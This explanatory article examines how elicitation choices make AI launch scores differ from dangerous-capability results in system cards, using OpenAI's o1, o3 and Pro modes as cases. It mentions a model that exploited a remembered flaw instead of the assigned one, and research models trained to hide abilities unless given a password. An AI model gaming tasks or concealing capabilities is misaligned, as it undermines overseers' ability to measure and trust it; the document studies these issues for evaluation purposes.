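# Differences in elicitation between AI launch benchmarks and dangerous capability reports

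## What elicitation is and why one model can have two sets of scores

In AI testing, elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's ability. It covers the wording of the prompt, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, the computing power it may use and any extra training for the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the same model can get very different scores on it if the tester changes these choices.

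AI developers publish scores in launch announcements to show customers how capable a new model is. They also publish scores in system cards, which they release with a model to report safety tests, as evidence of whether the model could give serious help with severe harms such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A developer that put more effort into elicitation for the launch scores than for the safety tests would make its model look more capable in the announcement and less dangerous in the system card.

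On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published a launch announcement and a system card for its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its dangerous capability evaluations by field and by capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. In AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below High. Sol's self-improvement rating is a rule-out claim, which is a claim that test results show a model to be below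 a threshold.

System cards often report ordinary capability tests too, and launch announcements sometimes advertise hacking scores. So it is more useful to compare claims that a model can do something with claims that it cannot, whichever document they appear in.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

If a model finds a security flaw, it can find at least that flaw, however generous the settings were. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such results as lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps more. Weak settings make a launch score too low, so the developer loses some publicity, but it is still true that the model can do at least what the score shows.

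The success has to be genuine. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from memory and used that to break in. OpenAI warned that the model's perfect score on the benchmark might be inflated for this reason. The model was still able to break into that software, but its success is weaker evidence that it can exploit flaws it has never seen.

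Ruling out a dangerous ability requires an upper bound on what the model can do, and failed tests provide one only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, but also because it refused, ran out of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) or misused a badly explained tool. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual reasoning. Evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it cannot, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. This inference assumes that elicitation was adequate, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify that assumption.

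How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. For misuse by people, evaluators have to bring out whatever an attacker could, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether their methods match attackers' resources. For a model that might act harmfully on its own, Barnett and Thiergart set a higher standard. They argue that evaluators must get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and that nobody knows how to show that they have. They conclude that current testing methods cannot establish upper bounds on those abilities. Outside reruns give them some support, since a new scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) has multiplied scores on a published hacking test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise judged current tests insufficient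 to rule out a given harmful capability.

That conclusion may be too strong in practice. A developer needs good reason to think that the limit of a model's ability is below the threshold, but does not need to know exactly where that limit is. A wide margin helps. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI called its own evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and also concluded that the model was below Critical in biology. Both can be true if better settings could not plausibly raise the model's scores to the threshold. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the best score was 0.45 against a provisional threshold of 0.75. On a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package, it was 0.528 against 0.600. The second margin leaves much less room for error in elicitation.

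### The settings

A **checkpoint** is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Developers often run safety tests before training has finished, so the version they test may differ from the version they sell. A proxy result is a result from one version or setting that a developer treats as valid for another it did not test. Product names don't show which version was tested. Lawrence Chan, a researcher on model evaluation, pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that a label like "GPT-4" covers a family of models. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with those of the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, although stronger versions of GPT-4 were available by then.

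One checkpoint can run in several configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as a single model with different levels of safeguards. A model gets no marks for a dangerous question it refuses to answer, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability has to correct for refusals.

Testers can count a refusal as a failure, count it as a success or leave the question out. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The model scored 63.33% when refusals counted as failures and 90.00% when refusals and partial answers counted as successes. The threshold, set by experts' consensus answers, was 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how OpenAI scored refusals and partial answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, left refused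 questions out when it tested the same model.

Counting every refusal as a success gives what OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound. This bound accounts only for refusals, not for what better tools or more attempts would have added. It can also overstate ability, since a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if it knows no more biology. OpenAI attributed some of Astra's large jumps to increased refusals.

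The alternative is a helpful-only model, which the developer trains to follow instructions without refusing. Evaluators then don't have to guess how refusals affected the score, but the helpful-only model is a different checkpoint and may not be the stronger one. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, OpenAI's helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

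Refusals affect launch comparisons too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions Claude Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top with this fallback, but lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

Adding worked examples to the prompt, or telling the model to reason step by step, can raise a score. Chan's example is OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o. The model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with step-by-step prompting, and 87.2% with the method used for the rival models' scores.

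Prompting may also fail to reveal an ability the model has. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide abilities unless given a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) brought out the more resistant type of hidden ability. These models were built to resist elicitation, so the experiment shows that a prompt-only test can miss an ability, but not how often this happens with ordinary models.

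Testers may give a model tools, such as a calculator, a web browser or a programming environment, or none at all. According to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*, Google listed Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam without tools and at 100.0% when it could run code.

For long tasks, the scaffold, which many developers call a harness, determines what the model remembers and what happens after an error. OpenAI disclosed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it had run ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, in its own scaffold with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The model scored 99.9%.

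Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Many products let users choose an effort level, which sets roughly how long the model reasons. OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", so the company tried several levels and reported the best result. More effort does not always improve the score. Anthropic noted in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. Some systems also use parallel test-time compute, which means they run several lines of reasoning at once and select or combine the results.

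A limit on tokens, turns or time can stop a model that was on its way to a solution. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. In the launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. According to a footnote, the 5.5% was due to a limit of 300 turns, and the older model scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. The limit roughly halved the older model's score, which made the new model's lead look larger than it was.

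### Attempts and scoring rules

The number of attempts needs some arithmetic. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k. As *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets it out, pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of that quantity over the tasks:

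pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. If every task has a success rate of 10%, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If half the tasks have a rate of 20% and the other half cannot be solved, the average is still 10%, but pass@10 is half of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 45%. The table adds an extreme case, in which the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest.

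| Success rates behind a 10% average | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Half at 20%, half at 0% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| A tenth at 100%, the rest at 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

So a pass@1 of 10% is consistent with a pass@10 anywhere from 10% to 65%. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the success rate on each task.

The effect shows up in results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reported in the launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it kept failing most of the tasks it failed once. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so nearly all its failures were due to chance.

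Testers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from n attempts at a task, c of which are correct. The estimate is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a success. It equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten attempts, the estimated pass@5 is 50%. *V-STaR* (2024) cites Chen and colleagues (2021) for this method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends reporting results for several values of k, because a change in training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

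Pass@k gives a model credit if any of its k attempts is correct, as if someone who knew the answer had chosen among them. A user without an answer key may choose a wrong one. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes two common ways of choosing. Majority vote submits the most frequent answer. Best-of-n submits whichever of n attempts a selection method, often another model, scores highest.

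Neither best-of-n nor majority vote can exceed pass@n on the same attempts. If the submitted answer is correct, at least one of the n attempts was correct, so pass@n also counts the task as solved. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measures the gap as pass@k minus the accuracy of the selection rule. A system that combines several attempts into a new answer can exceed pass@n, because the new answer may be right even when every attempt was wrong.

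The shortfall can be large. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), pass@k on mathematics problems rose past 95% as the number of samples grew, while every selection method levelled off before 100 samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula that helps to explain this. If the checker accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, the success rate falls short of 1 − (1 − τp)^n by at most n × f. For the 10% task, with ten attempts and a checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the formula gives a success rate between 47% and 57%, compared with a pass@10 of 65%. With many more attempts, the checker accepts more wrong answers, and further sampling stops helping.

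*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, with enough samples, majority vote picks the answer the model gives most often. If the correct answer turns up 10% of the time, majority vote will pick it as long as every wrong answer is rarer. But if one particular mistake turns up 30% of the time, more attempts lower the score, because they make the vote more likely to pick that mistake.

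The right scoring rule for a safety test depends on what an attacker can check. A hacker can see whether an attack program works and discard the failures, so pass@k is close to the real situation. Someone with ten versions of a laboratory protocol can't tell as easily which is right, so it may be fairer to score a single answer or one selected from several.

### Questions to put to each case

With so many settings, two scores for one model will often differ, and a difference alone proves little. Six questions sort the cases:

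- Did the developer test the same model, meaning the same checkpoint with the same safeguards?
- Did the model have the same compute, including effort level, token limit and parallel runs?
- Did it have the same tools and scaffold?
- Did the same scoring rule apply, with the same number of attempts?
- Was it the same benchmark, in the same version?
- Did the difference bear on a safety decision?

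For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the same 100% score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench in both the launch announcement and the system card. The system card counts the best progress over five attempts. OpenAI ran the test without production safeguards and concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Weak test settings could have undermined a claim that the model lacked dangerous hacking capability, but OpenAI made no such claim.

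The scoring of refusals came closer to affecting the outcome on the biology questions. Of OpenAI's four tests for the High level, the model passed the threshold on two when refusals counted as failures and on three when they counted as successes. OpenAI used the stricter reading and treated the model as High.

A measured mismatch exists when someone can compare two scores and identify the setting that differs. Often nobody can, because the developer has not published the settings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation settings is really a claim about a testing configuration. Missing settings are a reporting fault, but they do not show whether the safety test was weaker than the launch test or as strong.

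Different scores alone don't show that a developer intended to mislead, because the difference can have ordinary causes. Safety teams may test early checkpoints because they need results before release, while marketing teams may test the finished product because that is what customers will buy. Chan, who is harsh about launch announcements, allows that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate deception, since the performance of models is hard to know. In the GPT-4o case, he identified both the setting and the 1.5-point gap, and he credited OpenAI with disclosing its prompting method in a caption. He also thought OpenAI probably chose the higher number because it suggested a larger lead, which is a reasonable guess but one that two benchmark scores cannot confirm.

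## OpenAI's o1 and o3, tested and advertised in different versions

In the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI twice published scores for one version of a reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and sold customers a different version. It tested a weaker version of o1 for dangerous capabilities than the one it released, and it demonstrated a stronger version of o3 than the one it released four months later. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but enough is on record to tell which version produced which score.

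### The o1 checkpoint

OpenAI released o1 and the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) on 5 December 2024. Its Preparedness Framework then had four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated the model Medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated the model Low for cybersecurity and for autonomy, which covered self-improvement, escaping the developer's control and acquiring resources.

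Oddly, o1 often did worse in the card than o1-preview, the trial version that OpenAI had released in September.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 as tested |
|---|---|---|
| Collegiate hacking tasks, solved within 12 attempts | 25% | 13% |
| Professional hacking tasks, solved within 12 attempts | 16% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), single attempt | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests), at least a bronze medal within 10 attempts | 37% | 24% |

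On the hacking tasks, the model had a standard set of hacking tools and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI attributed the shortfall largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

The original card described the tested model as "near-final" without explaining how it differed from the product. On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the card that named two checkpoints. It had used the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness evaluations, which are its dangerous capability tests, and for external red teaming, in which outside experts probe a model for risks. It had used the version released on 5 December for its tests of refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), factual errors and bias. Further training between the two checkpoints had made o1 better at following instructions and formatting answers as required. OpenAI called these improvements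 incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had by then published *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He objected mainly that a card meant to check whether o1 was dangerous reported a substantially weaker model's results under o1's name. He also thought the scores were too poor to be a serious measure even of the weaker checkpoint. He had asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card covered the released model, but two days later he had no substantive answer. Without one, he got some details wrong. He assumed the refusal tests had used the older checkpoint, but OpenAI had run them on the release. He also assumed METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had worked with the final model, but it had tested an earlier one.

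Mowshowitz reproduces an online exchange in which an OpenAI employee posting as roon defended the card. Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way", and that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card, roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness tests were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase what they can do.

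### Whether the margin was wide enough

Roon's distinction is real, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because showing that a model is not dangerous requires an upper bound on its capabilities, while advertising a score does not. Roon's defence works only if the tested checkpoint's score plus the gain from later training is below the score at which the risk rating would change.

OpenAI published neither d nor T. The best evidence on d comes from SWE-bench Verified, one of OpenAI's autonomy tests. The near-final checkpoint of o1 scored 40.9% in the system card. On 17 December, OpenAI launched another version of o1 for software developers, and *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) advertised a score of 48.9%, eight points higher. These are the closest o1 results to a launch score and a safety score on the same test.

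Some of that gain may not apply to the model released on 5 December, because OpenAI had trained the later version further. The scaffold may also have changed. OpenAI used an open-source scaffold called Agentless for the card, because o1 could not yet run code or edit files with tools. OpenAI did not name the scaffold it used for the later score. The score for o1-preview is 41.3% in both documents, which suggests that the set-up did not change, though OpenAI may have copied the old figure. In the launch announcement, OpenAI described the new version as "maintaining the frontier capabilities we evaluated" in the card.

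OpenAI had blamed o1's weak hacking scores on poor instruction following. It then improved the model's instruction following but published no new hacking scores for it.

METR's results suggest that the settings could matter as much as the checkpoint. In a simple scaffold, o1 did worse than a publicly available model. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged about 70% of the remaining failures likely to be spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. It did not consider its result a good upper bound on o1's capabilities.

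OpenAI gave no score at which o1 would have moved from Low to Medium in cybersecurity or autonomy. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and made a judgement. The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it had rated o1-preview Low in both areas despite that model's higher scores. If the later training only brought o1 level with o1-preview, the Low ratings stand. By roon's own account, though, the released o1 was better than o1-preview.

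A High rating, which would have blocked the release, is much less plausible. In April 2025, the far stronger o3 solved 68% of collegiate and 59% of professional hacking tasks within 12 attempts, and OpenAI still rated it below High in cybersecurity, under a revised framework. In biology and chemistry, experts tried to design new weapons with a version of o1 that had no safety training. They rated 22 of their 34 trials Medium, 12 Low and none High. Mowshowitz would have been surprised by a High rating, but not by Medium ratings in more areas.

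OpenAI was probably right that its own rules allowed it to release o1, but the card did not show that the margin was wide enough. The two Low ratings are more doubtful. Those ratings had some practical effect, because OpenAI increased its monitoring in the areas it rated Medium.

### The o3 demonstration and the released model

OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December 2024, two weeks after releasing o1. One of its main results came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to test whether a system can adapt to tasks it has not seen. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples on 100 non-public tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

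The larger run used about 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. ARC Prize later used the prices of o3-pro, a higher-compute mode that OpenAI sold from 2025, to estimate that the smaller run cost $26 per task and the larger run $4,560. Paying a person to solve a task would cost about $5. ARC Prize published the compute behind both scores, so readers of its post could tell that an ordinary user would not get 87.5%.

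After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Compute setting | ARC-AGI-1, non-public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Demonstrated, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
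| Released, April 2025 | High effort | No valid score |

At medium effort, the model returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the lower of the two December results. At high effort, it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were right. ARC Prize did not treat this as a score, because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier.

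OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December version, had less test-time compute available and could take images as input. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products. It had trained the December version on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but did not train the released version on them directly. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from compute, the training tasks or the model itself.

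The other headline result was on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems. The Decoder gave o3's December score as 25.2%, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI's December announcement showed two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that month that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Gülen (2025) reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%, roughly matching the lower score. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the production model for cost, speed and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology.

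In the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, it may have used more test-time compute, and it ran a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290). Epoch's own settings may also have held the model back. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token budget tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly running out. The April test of o3 came before that change.

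OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath's 300 core problems and had access to most of the solutions, as Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The public learned of the funding only on the day of the o3 announcement. Outsiders therefore have reason to distrust the 25.2% score, though this does not show that OpenAI misused its access. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so neither the 25.2% nor the 10% is an exact measure of mathematical ability.

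On both benchmarks, the o3 that OpenAI advertised in December was stronger than the one it sold. That is a fault in advertising, and it does not mean that OpenAI's safety tests were weak. The mistake with o1 was more dangerous, because the public got a model more capable than the safety tests had measured. The o3 demonstration still matters for safety because it showed how much a large compute budget could add. A safety test at ordinary settings would not put an upper bound on what a well-funded user could do with such a budget.

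### Launch scores on a simpler test

The o3 affair raises the question of whether developers routinely inflate their launch scores. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it compared its own score for the best model it had tested with the published score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
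| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed. For each model, Epoch divided the difference by the standard error of its own measurement, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

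The test could not have detected small exaggerations, because a published score had to differ from Epoch's by roughly four to six points, depending on the model, to count as significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, but together the eight exceed Epoch's by an average of only 0.7 points. That is far less than the gap of more than 20 points between the demonstrated and released versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1.

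Epoch points out that the comparison covered only one model per developer and one benchmark. Scaffolds and long computation help less on that benchmark's short science questions than on FrontierMath. Developers could still have raised their scores by taking a majority vote over many answers, but Epoch found no evidence that they had. The comparison is good evidence that developers don't routinely report false scores, though it doesn't rule out large gaps on tests where compute and tools matter more.

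For the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, and the published version gave a higher score (Fortune, 2026). ARC Prize independently reproduced the launch result, measuring 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set-up. Other figures in the announcement changed more. One score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours on launch day and stood at 83% when Fortune published. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

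### What OpenAI's later cards state about the version tested

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) is more explicit about which versions were tested than OpenAI had been for o1. OpenAI ran dangerous capability tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates, the versions it was preparing to release. For some biology tests, the card also distinguishes the launch candidates' results from those of helpful-only models, as the later GPT-6 Astra card does.

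The final round addresses much of Mowshowitz's objection, because automated tests are easy to repeat and would detect a late gain in instruction following. It can't replace work that depends on people. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, but METR's published evaluation, which took 15 days, covered earlier checkpoints of both models.

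## OpenAI's Pro modes since o3-pro

The gaps in the o1 and o3 cases arose because OpenAI tested one version of a model and sold or demonstrated another. A Pro mode can create a similar gap even when the version is the same, because customers on OpenAI's more expensive plans can have the model spend much more computing power on each answer, while most published safety results come from the ordinary mode.

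OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking, then the company's main reasoning model, run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI does not specify in this definition how many lines of reasoning run in parallel, or whether the system selects one answer or combines several. Whether it combines them matters for safety testing because only a system that combines its attempts can exceed pass@n.

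### From o3-pro to GPT-5

OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, between o3 and GPT-5. It published no system card for o3-pro and relied on the card for o3, because the two used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that developers call the document a system card precisely because the model is not all that matters. If OpenAI skipped a full Preparedness assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches coming, Brundage wrote, "they should just say that". Readers later quoted the objection under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a March 2026 post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author ("SOTA" means state of the art).

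Mowshowitz, who had criticised the o1 system card, wanted to see o3-pro's own test results. OpenAI's safety framework relies on charts of such results, and o3-pro's would presumably differ from o3's.

Brundage would have been satisfied with a sentence of disclosure, but Mowshowitz would have accepted only new tests. OpenAI did supply such a sentence for o3 Operator, a variant of o3 that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in the model's card that the variant had minimal additional training and "inherits" o3's below-High ratings in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

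When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had not rerun the tests on Pro, because it had determined that the results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies". This statement covered its tests of behaviour, which check whether a model refuses forbidden requests, resists jailbreaks or deceives its users. The claim is fairly plausible for these tests, because they measure habits that come from training, and running a model several times does not retrain it. It isn't certain, though, because a system that selects the fullest of several answers could discard refusals.

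OpenAI made an exception for dangerous capabilities in biology and tested Pro as well, explaining that parallel compute can raise scores on some tests and that GPT-5 was already near the High threshold. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution, whichever mode a customer used.

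OpenAI described the biology results mainly for the tested models as a group. All of them beat the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting questions, and none reached the experts' 54% on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. On multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, o3 still scored highest, and no model beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find mistakes in unpublished protocols, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking came first, one point ahead of o3. If OpenAI counted Pro among the tested models throughout, parallel compute did not produce the best score on either of the last two tests.

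OpenAI ran all its dangerous capability tests of GPT-5 at the longest answer length it had trained the model to produce, a stronger setting than the highest then available to developers.

OpenAI reported no similar exception for cybersecurity, where it rated GPT-5 below High. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI said was probably because the larger model typically worked for a shorter time. If so, the larger model's score partly reflected how much compute it used, which is a reason to test it with more. Even so, the results were well short of High. Without hints, the larger model solved none of the five scenarios, and the smaller one solved only one, which was easy.

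### The March 2026 post on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. It published a system card for Thinking and advertised benchmark scores for Pro. Mahajan and the co-author set those scores beside the ones that Google and Anthropic had published for their leading models. (Google's "Pro" is the name of a model and does not refer to a parallel mode.)

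| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

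GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five rows, though its lead on GPQA Diamond was only 0.1 points. The companies gave their models different tools, so the comparisons that involve tools are rough, as the post acknowledges. The authors inferred that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking. None of the five benchmarks directly tests biological research or hacking, so the inference is a guess about how far general ability carries over to them.

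They found no public safety results for Pro. They said OpenAI might have tested Pro internally, but they would bet significant money that the company had not run tests as thorough as those in the Thinking card.

The authors had noticed the problem by accident while preparing a safety evaluation of another model, Kimi K2.5. They mistakenly ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, which cost them $6,000. They saw "quite a high uplift" and looked for official results to check it against, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro without a system card too.

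They reported one result from that run. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench that tests whether a model can read scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools (78.3%). They did not give a score for GPT-5.2 Thinking in the same set-up, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from Pro mode. Reading figures is also very different from making a weapon. Their "median guess" was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for dual-use biology (work that can serve both medicine and weapons) for at least two months, from its release on 11 December 2025 until Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February 2026.

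The authors added a prominent correction after readers responded. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, and others had already criticised it. Pro was probably the Thinking model inside a scaffold rather than a separate model. One author conceded in the comments that "SOTA system" would have been more accurate than "SOTA model".

The correction weakens the headline more than it weakens the complaint. The authors still argued that safety testers should care about the best available system. OpenAI evidently thought Pro was meaningfully better, since it charged much more for Pro, listed it separately for developers and published separate scores for it at launch. The authors also pointed out that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro on biology because GPT-5 was near a threshold. Outsiders could not tell whether the same reasoning applied to GPT-5.4 Pro, or whether OpenAI had tested it.

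For GPT-5.4, OpenAI published launch scores for the stronger Pro setting but a safety card only for the weaker Thinking setting. It is not clear that this put anyone in danger. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity. The authors thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs filters for dangerous content on its own servers. They proposed that a team of one to three people run existing safety tests on every major model released without a substantial safety card, and named cost as the main obstacle.

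### The separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro

Seven weeks after GPT-5.4, OpenAI published some of the missing kind of evidence for GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats that ordinary results are generally strong proxies for Pro, and adds that OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Reference level |
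|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | Below 80% | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80% (expert consensus) |
| Biochemistry | 30.97% | 32.32% | 39.26% | 30-point rise over GPT-5.4 Thinking |

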